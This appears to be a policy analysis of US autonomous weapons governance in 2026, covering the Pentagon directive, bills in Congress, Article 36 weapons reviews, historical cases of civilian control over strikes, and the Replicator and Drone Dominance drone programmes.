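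In a letter to Hegseth on 12 June, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democrat and former Marine, argued that rushing autonomous weapons could weaken the armed forces. A badly tested weapon might kill American troops or civilians in a country that hosts American forces, and that country might then close its bases or airspace to the United States. An enemy who understood this might trick a weapon into causing such an accident. Gallego asked whether the Pentagon had studied that danger and whether the group developing its autonomous weapons had any staff assigned to preventing civilian harm. He presents testing as a way to protect American power, which may persuade officials who would dismiss a purely ethical objection.

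### Congress tries to write the rule into law

On 8 June Chris Coons and Jack Reed, two senior Democratic senators, introduced a bill that would create a statute, which would be harder to change than a directive. The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (Coons and Reed, 2026) copies many of the directive's checks but makes some of them easier to pass.

| | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Coons-Reed bill (2026) |
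|---|---|---|
| Stated policy | Allow appropriate human judgement | "Maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, with continuous human oversight |
| Approval before development | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs | The under secretary for research and engineering |
| Approval before fielding | Two under secretaries and the vice chairman | The under secretary for research and engineering, after consulting the vice chairman |
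| How long approval lasts | Until the weapon or its use changes substantially | Three years |
| What officials can waive | Senior review, for urgent military need | An updated legal review, for a conflict or a compelling national interest |

The bill would leave the decision to a single official, who is also the Pentagon's chief technology officer and so has a strong interest in getting new technology into use. The under secretary for policy, whose job is to consider how a weapon might affect allies or start a crisis, would no longer have a veto. But the three-year limit would force the Pentagon to look again at weapons already in service, including some that had escaped review under the directive. The bill would also forbid using AI to decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon.

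One of the bill's exceptions covers weapons that no human monitors continuously. The secretary could use such a weapon after finding it safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives, unless one of the congressional defence committees objected within 30 days. The exception sensibly allows for the possibility that machines will eventually make fewer mistakes than people. But the committee veto may not survive a legal challenge, because the Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that Congress cannot overturn executive decisions by a vote of only one chamber, and a single committee has an even weaker claim to that power.

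The Republican-led Senate Armed Services Committee put much of the Coons-Reed text into its draft of the annual defence bill, along with parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly, a Democrat and former Navy combat pilot. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the draft would write the directive's review process into law and spell out what human judgement involves. Operators would have to be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control. The weapon would have to record how it selected its targets, and the Pentagon would have to log failures and near misses.

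If officials strictly enforced the requirement for manual control, it would restrict weapons far more than the directive does. The imagined drone that hunts for launchers is most useful where an enemy jams its radio link, and without that link nobody can take control of it. If officials instead accepted a weapon that switches itself off when something goes wrong, the requirement would change little. The committee also endorsed the policy of maximising the use of autonomy, so it probably did not intend a ban.

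Kelly's provision requires "ultimate human responsibility" for the use of force. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer write that it would effectively override the president's order by keeping humans in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. That probably overstates its effect, because a commander can be responsible for a weapon's attack without having approved the target, as commanders already are for mines. The draft also relies on the Pentagon's independent testing office to check these weapons, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

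The committee sent the whole bill to the Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it because of its $1.15 trillion cost and because Trump had gone to war with Iran in defiance of Congress. Other Democrats blocked the bill in the Senate in July over the war. The House passed its own version by 216 votes to 212, under a rule that attached it to a disputed voting law (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). None of these obstacles had much to do with autonomous weapons. The annual defence bill is the most promising way to get rules on such weapons through Congress because it nearly always passes, but including them in it also ties them to other disputes about defence.

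In mid-September the two chambers were about to start negotiating a joint text, according to the watchdog group POGO. No final version appears to have been published by early December, so it is uncertain whether the Senate committee's rules will be in the final text. A revised directive does not appear to be public either, three months after the president's deadline. If Hegseth has not issued one, the 2023 version still applies, including its requirement for senior review.

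A Pentagon memo of 30 November set deadlines for a planned Autonomous Warfare Command and stated that Hegseth could delegate existing powers if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation (Vincent 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Hegseth could also change the directive on autonomous weapons without Congress's consent, since existing law requires him only to notify Congress of a change and explain it.

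## Do legal reviews stop or change autonomous weapons?

Even if Hegseth rewrites Directive 3000.09, new American weapons will still need a weapons review, a check that they are lawful before troops use them. A separate Pentagon directive requires these reviews, which the US military has carried out since 1974, as Wood and Hamilton note in *Winning by the Rules* (2026). Lawyers judge only whether a weapon is lawful, a narrower question than in a senior review, so they may have to approve a weapon they think unwise.

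Most other countries have a treaty duty to do the same. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I (reproduced by the ICRC) obliges a state to determine whether using a new weapon, means or method of warfare would break international law "in some or all circumstances". The duty begins when the state studies a weapon and continues as it develops, buys or adopts it. Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, explains that an early review can be brief, and that a state buying a weapon must do its own review rather than rely on the seller's.

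A means of warfare is equipment that is not itself a weapon but directly affects a force's ability to attack. Buchan counts Israel's Lavender and Gospel as means of warfare because these programs suggested people and buildings to strike in Gaza, even though officers made the final decisions. The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, so Maven, which appears to need no senior review, may not require legal review either.

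### Who reviews weapons

More than 170 states are parties to Additional Protocol I, including China, Russia, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine. The United States, Israel, India, Pakistan, Iran and Turkey are not. Buchan names only two countries outside the protocol that review new weapons, the United States and Israel. The United States does so as a matter of policy and denies that Article 36 reflects customary law that binds all states, so in its view it could stop without breaking international law. The ICRC disagrees because it derives a duty to review weapons from the older Geneva Conventions, which every state has joined.

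Most parties to the protocol do not seem to comply with Article 36. By 2006, only nine states had confirmed that they had a review procedure, and Buchan cites a 2019 count of fewer than 20 states known to conduct reviews. The Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI (2017) warned that such low numbers could undermine the article as a check on new technology. SIPRI has published descriptions of the procedures in Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, Sweden, Switzerland, Britain and the United States. Other states may review weapons without announcing it.

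The government that wants a weapon also conducts its legal review, and no international body checks that review. The reviewer may be a standing committee, a single official or even a commander with a legal adviser. States often classify the results, so outsiders rarely learn how careful a review was.

### Reviewing a drone that finds its own targets

Imagine that a European army wants a fleet of autonomous launcher-hunting drones, of the kind that would need senior review in the United States. Its lawyers would consider how the army expects to use the drones, rather than every possible misuse, and work through roughly these questions:

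1. Does a treaty ban the weapon? No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons. The warhead could still be unlawful if it scattered bomblets and the state had joined the ban on cluster munitions.
2. Does it cause unnecessary suffering? An ordinary explosive charge aimed at vehicles probably does not.
3. Is it indiscriminate by nature? The drones must be able to attack a particular military target rather than whatever happens to be in the area, so the lawyers need test results.
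4. Would it do widespread, long-term and severe damage to the environment? Small warheads would not.
5. Does any other rule limit how the army may use it? Commanders must, for example, be able to avoid excessive harm to civilians.

The answers depend mainly on how well the drones distinguish launchers from other vehicles, and on where they fly. Suppose they recognise 95 percent of launchers and mistake 1 percent of civilian lorries for launchers. In a desert with 10 launchers and 100 lorries, they would attack 9.5 launchers and one lorry on average. In a farming district with 10 launchers and 2,000 lorries, they would attack the same number of launchers but 20 lorries, so about two-thirds of their attacks would hit the wrong vehicle. A reviewer could reasonably approve the drones for the desert and forbid them in the farming district, even though the software is the same. Rain, dust or camouflage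 could also raise the error rate above that measured on the test range.

Buchan describes a similar case, an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed on firm ground in good weather, but much less well at high speed on rough ground in bad weather. The reviewer can approve the vehicle and give commanders a checklist of conditions for its use. Written conditions also make it harder for a commander to claim ignorance later, which matters for command responsibility.

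Good test results may not be enough to satisfy legal reviewers. Developers often cannot explain why a neural network behaves as it does, so Buchan warns that a good record "may be more luck than judgement". An enemy might also alter a school bus so that the software classifies it as a military vehicle. If engineers cannot reassure the reviewers about these risks, the reviewers can restrict the weapon to defensive use or predictable surroundings, or require constant human control. They can reject the weapon if none of those limits is enough.

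Lawyers also disagree about the Martens clause, a passage in treaties on war that invokes "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". If these phrases are a separate legal test, a reviewer could reject even accurate drones because they let a machine decide to kill. Buchan thinks the clause only helps lawyers interpret other rules, and the US government denies that it prohibits any particular weapon.

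### Software that changes after approval

An artillery shell may stay the same for decades after it passes review, but a drone's recognition software may change within weeks because retraining it on recent images from the front makes it more useful. Article 36 covers "new" weapons but does not specify when a modified weapon becomes new.

Buchan would require a new review only after a material change, such as modifying defensive cyber software to attack enemy networks. Making a drone lighter to save fuel would not count. Other standards are stricter. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service, and Britain reviews any change in a system's use or capability.

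The Department of Defense requires a legal review when a service intends to modify an autonomous or semi-autonomous weapon. Before a weapon can pass senior review for use, tests must show that engineers can reprogram it quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Quick reprogramming makes a weapon safer, but lawyers must then check more often whether their approval still covers it.

Retraining is harder to classify than either of Buchan's examples. The retrained drones still hunt launchers, so their function is the same, but Wood and Hamilton point out that small changes to training data can significantly change a model's behaviour. If retraining raised the share of lorries mistaken for launchers from 1 to 3 percent, the drones would attack three lorries in the desert instead of one. The army would have to test the new version to discover this. Deciding whether a change is material therefore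 requires much of the work that exempting minor changes is supposed to save.

A series of ten updates might also produce a different weapon even if each is too small to require a new review. Reviewers can guard against this by comparing each version with the last one they approved, rather than the one just before it. That does not work for software that keeps learning in the field, because it can change without anyone releasing a new version.

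### Have reviews stopped any weapons?

Because governments keep most reviews secret, outsiders cannot tell how many autonomous weapons lawyers have rejected or altered. Even the reviews may not record a refusal if a lawyer persuades engineers to drop an unlawful feature early. Some states also consider in their reviews how the law may develop, which Buchan attributes to a wish not to pay for weapons that a treaty may soon ban.

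Several older American reviews are public, and they approved contested weapons, including combat shotguns and open-tip sniper bullets. In 1988 US Army lawyers raised no objection to lasers used to blind enemy soldiers, concluding that they would not cause unnecessary suffering. Diplomacy and public pressure later stopped these weapons. In October 1995 states agreed on a treaty banning lasers designed to blind, and the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser the same month.

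These cases may be unrepresentative, since governments have more reason to publish an approval that answers critics than a refusal that reveals a failed project. Still, the laser case suggests that reviews are much stronger when reviewers can apply a specific ban than when they have only a general standard such as unnecessary suffering.

Governments can also cite legal reviews when arguing against new bans, so even weak reviews may help them avoid stricter limits. *Australia's Approach to AI Governance in Security and Defence* (2021) recounts that Australia called a sweeping prohibition of autonomous weapons premature and emphasised Article 36 reviews as a way to manage the legal risks. Article 36 (2016), a campaign group named after the provision, argued that national reviews are not enough.

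### Are reviews too slow for war?

Armed forces in Ukraine have adapted software within days. Wood and Hamilton argue that testing an AI model for a legal review can take longer than building the next version. If a firm finishes a version every two weeks, and testing and review take six weeks, troops will always be using software at least three versions behind. That delay can also harm civilians if the newer versions make fewer mistakes.

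A review that starts only when a weapon is ready causes further waste, because a fault found then may affect every version built since it was introduced. Wood and Hamilton nevertheless oppose cutting reviews short. They want armed forces to place legal and operational advisers inside defence firms to catch problems during development. One weakness is that firms would choose when to use the advice, and a firm in a hurry may not ask an awkward question. Advisers may also find it hard to condemn a design they helped shape, so someone outside the firm still needs to make the final decision.

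Lawyers could also approve a set of limits instead of a single version. For the launcher-hunting drones, they might accept any update that mistakes no more than 1 percent of lorries for launchers in a standard test, as long as the targets and surroundings stay the same. Engineers could run much of that test automatically, and Directive 3000.09 already calls for automated testing whenever feasible. The lawyers would review the drones again only if an update failed or the army wanted to use them differently.

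The enemy adapts too, so someone has to keep the test current. A test built in spring may reveal little about the decoys in use by autumn. But this approach would remove much of the delay for routine updates while keeping a full review for new targets and places, where mistakes are most likely. The speed of war is therefore a good reason to change how reviews work rather than abandon them.

### What the UN talks could add

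The UN talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), a draft from the talks' expert group, said that states should review any modification that significantly affects how a weapon identifies, selects or engages targets. This would cover many retrained models. But the draft used "should" rather than "must", and it made sharing information about reviews voluntary. The coalition Stop Killer Robots (2026) wanted these provisions to become the basis for binding rules.

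Armenia's delegate said the revised draft of 3 September 2026 still included legal reviews, according to a transcript of the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). The group adopted its report the next day. The report's description of an autonomous weapon covers weapons and "technological components operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), Aurel Sari argues that the new wording could include a sensor or an analysis program merely because it can help select a target. States might then have to review it under Article 36, though Sari doubts whether they clearly intended that.

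In November the convention's members failed to agree to negotiate a binding treaty. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the experts will instead draft an instrument in 2027 and 2028, and states will then decide whether to make it binding. Løvold's *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) reports that Russia rejected even the word "negotiate". Decisions require consensus, so either Russia or the United States can also block a binding result. Unless states agree on a treaty elsewhere, reviewers will have to judge autonomous weapons by general standards like the one US Army lawyers used to approve blinding lasers.

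## Do better communications make civilian leaders keep decisions for themselves?

Before a war starts, directives and legal reviews limit what a weapon may do. Political leaders can also control force during the fighting by keeping certain decisions for themselves. A president who approves every strike leaves no such decision to a machine, so this habit could be a strong brake on automation. Good communications should make the habit easier to keep up.

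### Civilian control as supervision

The basic difficulty of civilian control, as the political scientist Peter Feaver described it in *The Civil-military Problematique* (1996), is that a country needs armed forces strong enough to do anything civilians ask, yet obedient enough to do only what civilians authorise. Samuel Huntington's *The Soldier and the State* (1957) had proposed professional autonomy as the answer, with civilians setting the goals and leaving military matters to officers, who in return stay out of politics. On this view, a president who picks bombing targets breaks the bargain. But it is often hard to say where military matters end. Bombing a television station, for example, is both a military act and a political one.

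In *Armed Servants* (2003), Feaver instead treats civilian control as a problem of supervision, like that of an employer who cannot see everything the staff do. Officers "work" when they do what leaders want and "shirk" when they follow their own preferences, even if they believe they know better. Their choice depends on whether they expect leaders to catch and punish shirking. According to the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld*, the theory's main prediction is that the more burdensome monitoring is, the less intrusive it is likely to be. Leaders also have little reason to watch officers they trust to share their goals.

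Better communications should lead civilian leaders to make more decisions themselves, because supervising officers takes less time and effort. Suppose the president would have forbidden one in 20 of the strikes that officers carry out when left alone, and each such strike does 100 units of political harm. Delegating then does an average of 5 units of harm per strike. If supervising a strike takes time and effort that leaders value at 20 units, they should delegate. If a live video link reduces that to 1 unit, they should decide for themselves.

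Delay can reverse this result. If waiting for approval lets one target in ten escape, and each target is worth 100 units, supervision loses an average of 10 units per strike, even when monitoring is free. Good records also make it safer to delegate, because officers are less likely to disobey if they know that leaders can review the video later. Cheap communications could therefore make leaders keep more decisions for themselves or delegate more of them.

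Better communications may also change what officers and presidents bargain about. Coletta and Feaver (2006), in *Civilian monitoring of U.S. military operations in the information age*, expect officers who are losing autonomy to bargain tacitly over how much force a president commits to a crisis. They find support for this by comparing limited military operations from different technological eras.

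### Johnson's target lunches

The most famous case of close civilian control depended little on new technology. Rolling Thunder, the American bombing of North Vietnam, lasted from March 1965 until the autumn of 1968. President Lyndon Johnson chose many of its targets at Tuesday lunches with Defense Secretary Robert McNamara, Secretary of State Dean Rusk and a few others. No military officer attended regularly until late 1967. The group worked from written lists, as a president could have done in 1944, and a proposed target might wait days or weeks for a decision.

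According to the legend, Johnson ran the whole campaign himself. HistoryNet quotes his supposed boast about his pilots: "They can’t hit an outhouse without my permission!" Parks (1982) writes that pilots and their commanders complained at the time of unwarranted limits on what they could attack and how, while senior civilians denied imposing them.

Johnson did impose limits, but he mostly chose from targets that officers had proposed. Kamps (2001), in *The JCS 94-Target List*, traces the main list to a working group under the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The group examined 451 possible targets, cut them to 99 in May 1964 and had settled on 94 by August. In August 1967 McNamara told a Senate subcommittee that the administration had authorised 302 of the 359 targets the chiefs had recommended by then. On most flights, pilots searched assigned areas for trucks, trains and boats rather than attacking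 listed targets. Johnson therefore had more control over the pace and geography of the bombing than over the individual targets.

It is harder to settle whether Johnson's control caused the campaign to fail. The chiefs wanted to hit all 94 targets within 20 days, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Kamps argues that Johnson's slow escalation wasted a sound plan, since North Vietnam went from 1,400 anti-aircraft guns in September 1964 to 7,500 by the end of the campaign. He quotes a North Vietnamese colonel, Bui Tin, who said that concentrated bombing would have hurt but that gradual bombing "didn't worry us". The historian Mark Clodfelter doubts that heavy bombing suited a war fought mainly by guerrillas until 1972. Kamps replies that regular North Vietnamese battalions were already moving south in large numbers by 1966. Johnson also feared that heavier bombing would bring China into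 the war, and nobody can know whether it would have.

In *Supreme Command* (2002), Eliot Cohen rejects the general claim that civilians lose wars by meddling. He describes how Lincoln, Clemenceau, Churchill and Ben-Gurion questioned their generals relentlessly, sometimes about small details, and won. Cohen thinks Johnson's mistake was to supervise the bombing without making his generals defend their strategy for the ground war. The four cases show that close control is compatible with victory, but Cohen chose leaders who had succeeded, and Hitler lost while interfering constantly with his generals.

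### A boat off Cambodia

By 1975 a president could intervene while an operation was under way. That May, Cambodian forces seized the American container ship *Mayaguez*, and US aircraft tried to stop boats from carrying its crew to the mainland. A pilot reported that one fishing boat seemed to have Caucasians aboard. The report reached President Gerald Ford during a National Security Council meeting, and he told the military not to sink the boat. The crew was on it. Cambodia soon released them, but 41 American servicemen died in the rescue operation.

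Ford's control was still far from complete. One of the air strikes he ordered on the mainland never took place, and he later wrote that nobody had given him a satisfactory explanation. In Feaver's terms this looks like shirking, though the defense secretary, a civilian, may have been responsible for it.

### Three vetoes over Kosovo

NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days in 1999 to stop its violence against ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Only some of the 19 allies approved individual targets, although a second legend, which grew out of this campaign, holds that all of them had to approve every one. Short, the American general who commanded the air war, recalls in *Operation Allied Force from the Perspective of the NATO Air Commander* that leaders in Washington, London, Paris, Rome and Berlin approved fixed targets, while he could attack tanks and other mobile targets whenever he liked. According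 to Lambeth (2001), in *NATO's Air War for Kosovo*, only the United States, Britain and France reviewed individual targets once the campaign had widened, and the other allies voted on new categories of target.

The three leaders agreed on their vetoes early in the war, as Priest (1999) recounts in *Bombing by Committee*. The sight of a burning ministry in Belgrade had shocked the French president, Jacques Chirac, who asked for a say in all crucial decisions. The castle where he was staying had no secure line to Washington, so a US team brought him a secure telephone. Chirac got better communications because he wanted more control, the reverse of what the simple theory would suggest.

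President Bill Clinton thought approvals were already too slow, and proposed that each leader reserve a veto over certain kinds of strike. Chirac chose a veto over strikes on targets in Montenegro, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, chose one over strikes by B-52 bombers flying from Britain. All three would review strikes likely to kill or affect many civilians.

Approval times varied widely. The French agreed overnight to an attack on an air base in Montenegro. Approval to strike the Socialist Party headquarters in Belgrade took much longer, because NATO estimated that the attack could kill up to 350 people. Jets were on their way there on 12 April when the Pentagon learned that journalists were inside, and General Joseph Ralston ordered the jets back. French officials then asked for more study, and NATO did not hit the building until 21 April. France rejected only one target outright,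 a bridge where civilians had gathered as human shields.

Politicians caused only part of the delay. Lambeth describes how a proposed target went from intelligence analysts in England to planners in Belgium and Germany, then to lawyers, a coordinating board, an admiral in Naples and finally General Wesley Clark, NATO's commander, who reviewed every target himself. The most sensitive targets then went on to the political leaders.

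Short told the Senate that French vetoes may have prolonged the war, according to Tully (1999). GAO's *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001) found that many American officers blamed the political limits more generally, but added that the limits may also have kept the alliance together. That is a strong argument for the limits, because a faster campaign would have been useless if allies had withdrawn their bases halfway through. By the end of the war, commanders could approve military targets themselves if they expected little harm to civilians.

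### The missed shot at Mullah Omar

On 7 October 2001, the first night of the war in Afghanistan, a Predator drone followed a convoy that probably carried Mullah Omar, the Taliban's leader. An Air Force crew flew it from the CIA's grounds in Virginia, 7,000 miles away. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the war, watched the video in Florida, and senior officers watched it in the Pentagon. Lieutenant General Charles Wald, who was running the air campaign from Saudi Arabia, could not see it because the screen was in a separate building, out of sight of foreign officers.

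According to Whittle's *How We Missed Mullah Omar* (2014), the convoy entered Kandahar at 1:10 a.m. and stopped at a compound a few minutes later. At 2:12 Wald's deputy, Major General David Deptula, asked for a direct line to the CIA. Fighter-bombers were due at about 3:10, but Deptula then learned that Franks meant to decide personally whether they could bomb the building. The aircraft had not yet bombed it when an unidentified person said "Cleared to fire". The Predator hit a vehicle outside, and Omar escaped.

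The Independent soon repeated a magazine report that blamed the missed shot on bureaucracy in the chain of command and described Rumsfeld as enraged. Deptula remained angry for years. He says in Woods's *The Story of America's Very First Drone Strike* (2015) that jets with 1,000-pound bombs were two minutes away. That is hard to reconcile with Whittle's times, so it is unclear how good the chance was. Deptula also says that nobody has established for certain who gave the order to fire. The link worked well that night, but too many people with access to it thought the decision was theirs.

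Franks was a general, so this was not strictly civilian control. He kept the decision because President George W. Bush and Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld had told him that civilian deaths could turn Muslims against the United States. At the start of the war, Rumsfeld reserved the right to approve sensitive targets, but after two days he gave most of that authority to Franks because the arrangement was unworkable. A year later, the military gave the final approval for a CIA drone strike in Yemen, which Franks's deputy followed on live video from Florida, according to Airwars' *‘OK, fine. Shoot him.’* (2012). Live video often moved decisions up to a distant headquarters, but not as far as a politician.

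### The rules for drone strikes

Later drone strikes are a better test of the theory because leaders repeatedly changed the rules while the video links stayed at least as good.

President Barack Obama's May 2013 guidance for strikes outside recognised war zones required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would die. Lawyers and senior officials from several agencies reviewed each proposed target, and the president decided when they disagreed or when the target was an American. In 2017 President Trump declared parts of Yemen and Somalia areas of active hostilities, which let commanders strike there without White House approval, and he replaced Obama's guidance with looser rules. President Joe Biden restored White House approval in 2021 and made it formal policy in 2022. Early in 2025 Pete Hegseth gave commanders more freedom again, and no public order appears to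 have reversed this since.

Communications made close control possible, but these reversals happened because the presidents' use of it depended on how much they trusted commanders and feared civilian deaths.

Even under the closest control, the president usually decided whom forces could kill and let officers decide when, rather than watching a screen and giving the order to fire. A Pentagon study that *The Intercept* published in 2015 found that approving a target in Yemen or Somalia took 58 days on average in 2011 and 2012. Forces then had 60 days to carry out the strike.

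### When the link breaks

A live communications link slows the delegation of decisions to machines, because a military has little need to let software decide when a commander can see the target and approve the strike in time. The same link helps uncrewed aircraft to spread, since the Predator could not have flown without it.

An enemy can jam the link to an uncrewed weapon. Fibre-optic cables, terminal guidance and nearby crewed aircraft can still keep a person involved, but they leave the choice with someone near the fighting, so they preserve a captain's control much more than a president's. All of these may be impractical deep inside defended territory. If so, leaders must choose between a weapon that selects its own targets and no uncrewed attack.

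Even with a working communications link, a leader may not have time to decide if events move too fast or there are too many targets. A ship's crew has seconds to stop a missile, so a president cannot take part. If Maven lets staff process 5,000 targets in a day, a leader who spent one minute on each would need 83 hours. Close political control is therefore a stronger brake in small, slow campaigns than in a war between great powers. NATO, for example, had approved only about 50 targets when it began bombing Yugoslavia.

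Leaders who distrust their officers may prefer a machine once they can no longer supervise, because software has no career to protect and no loyalty to a service. But officers and engineers still write its instructions and choose its tests. A service that disliked a political limit could get round it by defining "military vehicle" loosely. Leaders would have to catch this by reading test reports, which is much harder than watching a video.

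### Rules written in advance

Leaders have long controlled force through rules as well as individual decisions. Under the three vetoes over Kosovo, for example, leaders reserved certain categories of strikes for their own approval, and commanders could carry out the rest. An autonomous weapon extends this method by applying the rules without a person to interpret them.

In some ways this increases civilian control. A machine that works properly applies a limit every time, including when its unit is angry or afraid, and its records can show what it did. Written rules also let more civilians take part, because only a few people can watch a live strike, but legislators can debate a rule months beforehand, as the Senate Armed Services Committee did with its requirements for autonomous weapons.

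The disadvantage is that leaders have to foresee what will matter. If Ford had sent an autonomous drone with orders to sink any boat leaving for the mainland, it might well have killed the crew he was trying to save. Ralston turned the jets back over Belgrade because of news that arrived during the mission. A programmer could add exceptions for hostages and journalists, but the weapon would still have to recognise them, and the exceptions probably wouldn't cover the next surprise.

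Rules for machines must also be more exact than rules for people. Obama's officials could agree on "near certainty" without giving a number, but a weapon needs one. If its estimates are accurate and it attacks whenever it calculates at least a 95 percent chance that the target is correct, it could hit the wrong target in up to 50 of every 1,000 strikes. Raising the threshold to 99 percent lowers that maximum to 10, but more real targets escape. If political leaders do not choose the threshold, an engineer or a staff officer will.

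On balance, advance rules give leaders more control over routine strikes and less over unusual ones, which are often the ones they care about most. Leaders can reduce this loss of control by keeping missions short and search areas small, so that less can change before the weapon is back in contact. But those limits also make the weapon less useful in the long-range missions where the case for letting it choose its own targets is strongest.

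## Can civilian leaders push automation past the services?

Political leaders can use their authority over the armed forces to speed up automation as well as to restrain it. Posen's theory predicts that they will speed it up when rivals grow more dangerous. Since 2023, two American administrations, one from each party, have tried to get cheap drones to troops faster than the services would have.

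### Replicator

In August 2023 Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced the Replicator initiative, a plan to give troops "multiple thousands" of cheap autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months. The Pentagon calls such systems attritable, meaning that a commander can accept losing them. Hicks wanted them to offset China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and troops. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, ran the initiative.

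Hicks funded Replicator with money the services already had instead of seeking a separate budget. She said this would get weapons to troops faster without "new bureaucracy". A committee of the services managed the choice of aircraft.

The first systems reached troops in May 2024 (Rosenberg, *First Replicator unmanned systems delivered to US armed forces*). By the August 2025 deadline, the Replicator initiative had delivered only hundreds. The Pentagon keeps the exact number secret, according to The Washington Times (2025). Most of the systems delivered were Switchblades, according to Steckler. An operator launches these small munitions from a tube, and they circle until they dive onto a target. A Switchblade costs roughly $100,000, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000.

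Replicator's defenders count it as a success. T.S. Allen, who directed it until a few months before the deadline, told a Brookings Institution panel that his team had delivered hundreds of drones and "put thousands more on contract". He called the result "sort of, mission accomplished" (Aviation Today, 2025). Others argue that the number of drones mattered less than a second aim, which was to give the Pentagon a faster, repeatable way to buy weapons.

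Allen has a point about speed. The Fire Scout helicopter drone flew in 2013, a year after the Navy ordered it, but the Navy did not clear it for operations until 2019. By that standard, thousands of drones arriving a year late would still be quick. But Hicks set the deadline herself, and outsiders cannot check how many of the contracted drones arrived later.

### Why Replicator fell short

Much of the evidence on why Replicator fell short comes from Steckler's interviews with two officials who worked on it. Both blamed bureaucracy. Two people are a small sample, and officials from a disappointing programme have a reason to blame its procedures, but their account is specific enough to assess.

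The money belonged to the services, so they could require the Replicator team to use existing contracts instead of faster ones. The Pentagon also split responsibility for the Switchblade, a single weapon, between one office for the aircraft and another for the munition. Such rules slow down almost everything the Pentagon does. The Army took 12 years to replace its fitness test, even though the change threatened nobody's career or preferred weapon.

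Evidence of resistance from the services is weaker. Their committee chose an expensive munition from an established supplier, as a cautious organisation might. Steckler suggests the officers may have lacked the technical knowledge to choose better. Hicks's deadline also favoured that choice, because only a weapon already in production was likely to arrive in the thousands within two years.

American industry also had few cheap drones to offer, so even a service that wanted drones would have bought few. Chinese firms supply about 90 percent of the US commercial drone market, and the United States restricts Chinese parts in its weapons. In March 2026 Owen West, the Pentagon's senior adviser on small drones, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that the Pentagon had been paying $30,000 or $40,000 for a type of drone that adversaries buy for about $500, according to the transcript of *To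 Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026).

The technology was not fully ready either. The Switchblade performed poorly in Ukraine because its early tests had not prepared it for heavy jamming. Delivering thousands on time might therefore have been worse than delivering hundreds.

On this evidence, contracting rules and a weak drone industry explain more of the shortfall than hostility to drones does. The services mattered mainly because they controlled the money and so could set the terms for how a civilian initiative spent it.

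### Drones with their own money

The Trump administration kept Replicator's aim but changed how the Pentagon paid for it. In 2025 the whole portfolio moved to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG) inside Special Operations Command. Inside Government Contracts, a law firm's blog, attributes the choice to the command's speed, flexible buying rules and regular work with all the services.

Hegseth first tried to work through the services. In a July 2025 memo, quoted in UAS Vision's *Unleashing U.S. Military Drone Dominance*, he ordered each service to create an independent office for uncrewed aircraft and told the offices to compete with one another. He also started the Drone Dominance Program, which buys small attack drones centrally. Its managers have committed $1.1 billion over 18 months, out of $2.5 billion that Congress provided for small drones in 2025.

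The programme holds four competitions. For the first, in February 2026, 25 firms brought drones to Fort Benning, Georgia. About 100 soldiers, marines and special operators spent two weeks flying them on trial missions, such as hitting a target ten kilometres away, and judged whether they would take each one to war. The Pentagon then prepared to order 30,000 drones from the winners. According to the U.S. Army's *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply*, the plan was to pay 12 firms $5,000 per drone in the first round. In the last round, five firms would supply 150,000 drones at $2,300 each.

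This design avoids several of Replicator's problems. The money does not come out of a service's existing budget, the people who will use the drones help choose them, and firms know the price and quantity in advance. But it cannot quickly repair American industry. SkyFall, a Ukrainian manufacturer working with a British-based partner, won the first competition by more than ten points.

The programme's target also seems to have shrunk. The original plan was for more than 300,000 drones, but in written testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee in March 2026, West promised "over 200,000" by January 2028.

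In November 2026 the Pentagon announced that it had sent more than 25,000 drone and counter-drone systems to its forces in the Middle East that year for about $782 million, according to Newsroom America. That averages about $31,000 per system, so the total must include many items that cost far more than a $5,000 drone. The figure suggests a much larger effort than Replicator's hundreds, but the two aren't directly comparable because the 25,000 includes counter-drone equipment.

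One weapon did arrive quickly. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a firm with perhaps as few as 15 employees, won a $30 million contract for LUCAS, an attack drone copied from Iran's Shahed. American forces were firing it at Iran by early March 2026. The contract came through a Pentagon programme, set up in 2022, that pays to move promising technology into production.

These results support the two officials' account of what went wrong with Replicator but do not prove it. Drone Dominance buys simpler weapons than Replicator did, and by 2026 the war in Ukraine had persuaded most doubters that such weapons work. The Pentagon might have bought many more drones even through the old channels.

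So far, civilian pressure has done more to spread uncrewed weapons than to hand decisions to machines. Travis Metz, who manages Drone Dominance, told senators that operators are always "on the loop", meaning they supervise the drones and can step in. But he also said the second competition, planned for August 2026, would require firms to start building drones that do not need constant piloting. A buyer who rewards that feature in each round will steadily get more automation without ordering an autonomous weapon.

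### The $54.6 billion request

In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to raise DAWG's budget from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion, about 240 times as much. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reported that this appeared to be the largest one-year rise for any defence programme or office.

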